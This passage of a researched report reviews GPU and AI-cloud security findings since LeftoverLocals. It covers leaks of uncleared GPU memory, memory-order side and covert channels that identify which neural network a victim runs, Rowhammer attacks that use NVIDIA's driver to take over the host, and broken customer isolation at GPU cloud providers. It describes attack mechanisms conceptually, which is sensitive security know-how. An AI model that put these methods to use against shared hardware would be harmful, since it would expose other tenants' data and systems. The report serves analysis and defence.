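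Levine and colleagues dealt with this by deliberately changing, or mutating, the test. Swapping the order of the two reads makes the forbidden result legal, and it should then appear occasionally. The mutated program imitates a GPU that wrongly reorders its reads. A testing set-up that rarely detects the imitated fault would be unlikely to catch the real one, so the researchers could score different set-ups and choose the most sensitive without needing a broken GPU.

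They applied the method to WebGPU on four GPUs and made testing about a thousand times faster than in earlier work. They found two bugs in WebGPU implementations, one of which led to a change in the specification. Their approach then became part of WebGPU's official conformance test suite, which browser makers use to check their products.

A similar test could be built for LeftoverLocals. Vulkan's isolation clause could supply the rule, and the writer and listener programs already look for violations. A driver known to leak could take the place of a mutant. If the test failed to find the canary there, its clean results on other devices would be weak evidence that those devices don't leak. This check matters because drivers like Mesa's leaked only if the attacker's kernel ran before the wipe, and a test that always ran the listener after the wipe would have passed them.

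A leak test would be harder to engineer in some ways than a memory-consistency test. It needs two separate processes that take turns on the GPU, whereas Levine and colleagues could test threads within one program. It also has to distinguish another program's data from the listener's own. Arm told CERT/CC that the unexplained values on its devices came from memory reused within the same process. A portable test also needs a common programming interface. Sorensen and Khlaaf praised Vulkan for providing one across many vendors' GPUs, but a new AI chip that works only with its maker's own software would need its own test.

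## What later findings say about the wider claim

Sorensen and Khlaaf drew a conclusion about the whole stack from one flaw and one audit. Researchers have since reported many more flaws in GPUs and the systems around them, so the conclusion can now be tested more fairly. A new flaw supports it best if an ordinary security review would have caught the flaw, because that suggests nobody had done one. It also matters which layer the flaw is in, since Sorensen and Khlaaf had little evidence about anything between the GPU driver and the model.

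### More memory that nobody had cleared

In the same month as LeftoverLocals, *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) described a leak of values left in a GPU's registers. AMD catalogued the flaw as CVE-2024-21969 and rated it medium severity. According to AMD, a malicious shader could read leftover pixel data because the GPU did not clear its registers properly.

The 2013 experiments also involved registers. When a program needs more register space than it can have, the system moves the excess to global memory. On NVIDIA's cards, that space could already belong to another program, and Di Pietro and colleagues exploited this to reach global memory through the registers. The leak AMD catalogued instead came from the registers themselves.

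In 2025 AMD published CVE-2024-36353, which concerns data left in its GPUs' global memory, the oldest form of the problem. Lee and colleagues had reported uncleared memory on AMD's GPUs in 2014, and *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) noted that GPUs did not erase their memory, so data remained after the program that stored it had ended.

The three leaks, in local memory, registers and global memory, are good evidence that nobody at AMD had asked what its GPUs clear between users. A reviewer who asked would have checked all three places and probably found every leak. But the leaks are hardly three independent confirmations, because a single omission, failing to clean up properly between users, could explain them all. They also come from the same layer as LeftoverLocals, so they strengthen the case about GPUs without extending it to the rest of the stack.

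### Leaks that break no rule

Sorensen's later work turned from missing safeguards to gaps in the rules. Web browsers had seemed safe from LeftoverLocals because of WebGPU's memory checks. *SafeRace* (2025), by Sorensen and colleagues, examined whether those checks still work during a data race, where two threads access the same memory location without coordinating and at least one writes to it.

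The difficulty arises because a browser translates WebGPU code into other GPU languages before running it, and in some of these a data race is undefined behaviour. A compiler may then assume that no race occurs and remove a safety check as unnecessary. The researchers found that the rules allowed this but did not find a way to exploit it on existing systems. They proposed tighter rules and a compiler step to keep races from affecting the calculations that decide which memory a program accesses.

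The gap was in the specifications, where one language's guarantees did not carry over to the next. An ordinary review of a browser or a driver could easily miss it, because each might correctly follow its own specification. *SafeRace* therefore provides little evidence of neglect, but it supports Sorensen and Khlaaf's request for a study of which layer should enforce which security property.

*MEMORY DISORDER* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) later showed that programs can leak information even when the hardware behaves as specified. Sorensen, a co-author, did the work while at Trail of Bits. The attack relies on a small test of memory order, much like those in *MC Mutants*. Two memory locations, x and y, both start at 0. One thread writes 1 to x and then 1 to y, while another reads y and then x. If the second thread reads 1 from y but 0 from x, the processor has carried out some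 of these operations out of order.

This result involves two different locations, unlike the forbidden result in *MC Mutants*, and many processors are allowed to produce it because reordering makes them faster. It happens more often when other programs are using the memory system heavily. An attacker can run the test many times, count how often the result appears, and infer something about what else is running without reading any of the other programs' data.

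Siddens and colleagues looked for this signal on three CPUs and three GPUs by running the test with and without another process straining the memory. They found it on all six, though its strength varied. It appeared on AMD's RX 7900 XT, which had leaked in the LeftoverLocals tests, but also on NVIDIA's RTX 4070, which had not, and on Apple's M3, which already contained Apple's fix for that leak.

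On the M3, Siddens and colleagues could tell which of five common image-recognition networks a victim was running, because each produced its own typical number of reorderings. On an Intel CPU, they needed about five seconds of observation to identify the network with up to 100% accuracy. These were closed-world tests, meaning the attacker chose from a short list of networks it had already measured. The method did not recover anyone's data, and the results do not show that it would recognize an unfamiliar network.

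Siddens and colleagues also built a covert channel, which lets two cooperating programs pass messages that the system should block. On the M3 it carried up to 16 bits per second with 95% accuracy. At that rate, the 4,096 numbers that revealed one token in LeftoverLocals, or 131,072 bits, would take more than two hours to send, and the program holding them would have to be written to send them. Siddens and colleagues think a better-tuned version could reach nearly 30,000 bits per second on Intel-type CPUs, which would make the channel much more useful for secretly sending data out.

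This kind of leak is harder to fix than uncleared memory. When a chip leaves data behind, the vendor can make it clear the memory before the next program starts. Reordering passes no data between the programs, so there is nothing to clear, and the processor is allowed to reorder, so there is no rule to enforce. Forbidding reordering would slow down legitimate programs. Engineers also cannot easily target a narrower cause, because vendors do not document which parts of the hardware produce the reorderings. AMD's isolation mode might help on its GPUs by making programs take turns, but it would also slow them down.

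Processes are also taking turns on the GPU less often. Siddens and colleagues showed that Apple's GPUs run work from different processes in parallel, and NVIDIA offers settings that allow the same. More sharing of this kind gives an attacker more to observe.

An ordinary review would probably have missed the Memory DisOrder signal, and every one of these chips would have passed a conformance test. Half of the affected devices were CPUs, which experts have studied far more closely than GPUs. The finding therefore suggests that review has limits, and is poor evidence that GPUs in particular lack review.

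### NVIDIA's memory chips and NVIDIA's driver

LeftoverLocals was not found on NVIDIA's GPUs, but two 2026 papers from the University of Toronto describe attacks on them that use Rowhammer, a weakness in DRAM, the type of memory chip that holds a GPU's global memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. When a program accesses one row of cells very rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Researchers had known of the effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade when the Toronto group first produced it on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025, in an attack called GPUHammer.

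Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used these random-looking errors to take control of a whole computer. They tested six banks of memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and found 34 bits they could flip. Nine were positioned where they could corrupt a page table, the GPU's record of where each program's data is. With one such error, an ordinary program gained access to all of the card's memory in under 20 seconds.

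Lin and colleagues captured another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. By changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematical library, they also reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. NVIDIA's software wiped memory after a program freed it, a precaution the older leaks had shown to be necessary, but the attacker read the key while the program was still using it.

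The fault described so far is physical, but taking over the rest of the computer required a separate flaw in NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the CPU with high privileges and exchanges messages with the GPU through shared buffers. The driver used values from these buffers, such as the length of a message, without checking them. An attacker who controlled the GPU could supply a false value and make the driver overwrite other memory. Lin and colleagues read the code and found dozens of places where the driver failed to check such values. Some checks existed, but only in versions built for debugging.

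This half of the attack also got past the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The IOMMU confined the GPU to the driver's buffers, but those buffers held the unchecked values.

Lin and colleagues confirmed the driver flaw in a wide range of driver versions and on two other NVIDIA GPUs, where they simulated the flipped bits because they could not produce real ones. The complete GPUBreach attack worked on one model of card, with its error correction switched off. Saileshwar's statement in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* that GPUBreach "affects every GPU user" therefore goes further than the evidence.

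That condition was realistic, as Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left error-correcting code (ECC) off by default. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU correct a single flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. It takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%. NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the defense against GPUHammer in July 2025, in a notice quoted by The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

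The answer held for about a year, until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) described a much more intense way to hammer the memory in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. With ECC on, they recorded 94 errors on an A6000 that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it corrected wrongly without reporting a problem. Both kinds of error could lead to takeover, though under different conditions.

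Two other teams had published attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge by early April 2026. Both needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to a report reproduced in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

| Attack that took over the host | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | Off | On |
| GPUThor, using a detected error | On | Off |
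| GPUThor, using an undetected error | On | On |

Some coverage made GPUThor sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported a takeover on all four cards with ECC enabled, but Lin and colleagues could test this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the others did not let them enable ECC. The preparation took four days, on a machine the attacker did not share. The researchers saw no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with two other types of memory, including HBM, which data-centre GPUs usually use.

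NVIDIA has responded mainly with advice. After the GPUBreach team reported its findings in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. It learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and published guidance on 21 August. According to a summary that OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, wrote for its members, the guidance recommends switching on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors, and using data-centre products where security matters more. NVIDIA assigned no vulnerability number.

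According to OSG, NVIDIA advised that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. But Lin and colleagues reused the GPUBreach method to take over a host with the IOMMU on. The driver's unchecked inputs are therefore important. NVIDIA cannot repair memory chips already in customers' machines with a driver update, but it could make the driver check what it receives from the GPU, as the GPUBreach paper recommends.

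The driver flaw is probably the best support for Sorensen and Khlaaf's claim to emerge since 2024, and it comes from the vendor whose GPU had passed their test. Reviewers routinely look for this kind of flaw, as long as they don't assume that the GPU is trustworthy. A threat model, which was the first thing Sorensen and Khlaaf had asked vendors to produce, would have made that assumption explicit. The physical weakness is a different case, because reviewing code would not reveal that a memory chip loses charge. Several companies' chips have had that problem for years.

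From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's data-centre chips can also confine the effects of a detected memory error to the program that triggered it. NVIDIA's hardware partitioning may add protection, but Lin and colleagues did not test GPUBreach against it and list its effect as unknown.

### Broken isolation at AI cloud providers

Sorensen and Khlaaf conceded in 2024 that exposure was limited, but those limits depended on cloud companies keeping their customers apart. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) describes how well some neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, kept customers apart. Nanos, Harshe, Bhatt and their co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026.

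The testers found ways to see information about other customers, read their data and gain administrator rights on shared servers. At one provider they could run code inside another customer's account, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own.

Hardly any of these problems originated in a GPU. At the provider where the testers crossed between accounts, several customers shared the software that manages containers, contrary to its maker's guidance. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, and a management service on every machine was open to the internet. Another provider's monitoring dashboard used a single access key that gave access to every customer's records, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. Two more providers had misconfigured the security keys on their internal networks, and on one of these networks the testers could list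 532 machines and other endpoints.

Two of the problems did involve NVIDIA's products. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU, had a flaw that let a malicious container run code as administrator on the machine hosting it. NVIDIA had issued a fix, but several providers were still running old versions. The testers escaped from containers that ran inside virtual machines, which gave customers a second layer of protection. They did not try to break out of the virtual machines.

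The other problem concerned BlueField, an NVIDIA network card that contains a small computer. Providers use it to enforce the separation between customers. By default, the card trusts its server's administrator, but providers often give that role to the customer renting the server. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where a customer could reach the card's internal computer. Anything a customer changed there could remain after the provider had wiped the server for the next customer. As with the GPU driver, the default reflects a choice about whom to trust that does not suit how people now use the product.

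An ordinary security review would have caught nearly all of these failures, as the testers acknowledge. They used standard tools to look for publicly known flaws. Most of the failures were in cloud networks and management software, outside the stack that Sorensen and Khlaaf were discussing. The failures support a related claim, that companies have deployed AI systems faster than they have secured them. They also weaken the reassurance that cloud providers keep attackers away from other people's GPUs, although an attacker who can already run code in a victim's account has little need to read leftover memory.

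Nanos and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 providers had each problem, so it is hard to tell how common these failures are. They also do not name the providers with the worst ones. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells research and publishes ratings of these companies.

The same report contains evidence of improvement. Every provider fixed the problems, or confirmed in writing that it had, within the 90 days that SemiAnalysis allowed. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all pay outsiders who report flaws, and Microsoft and Google offer six-figure rewards for the most serious ones in their clouds. Among the newer companies, Nanos and colleagues knew of only one, Together, that paid such bounties. Payments can also be small, as when Google paid the GPUBreach team $600.

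Nanos and colleagues also counted a sharp rise in published vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software. They think this is more likely because the software is changing faster and has more users than because more experts are examining it. If more experts are examining it, Sorensen and Khlaaf's description would be less accurate now than in 2024.
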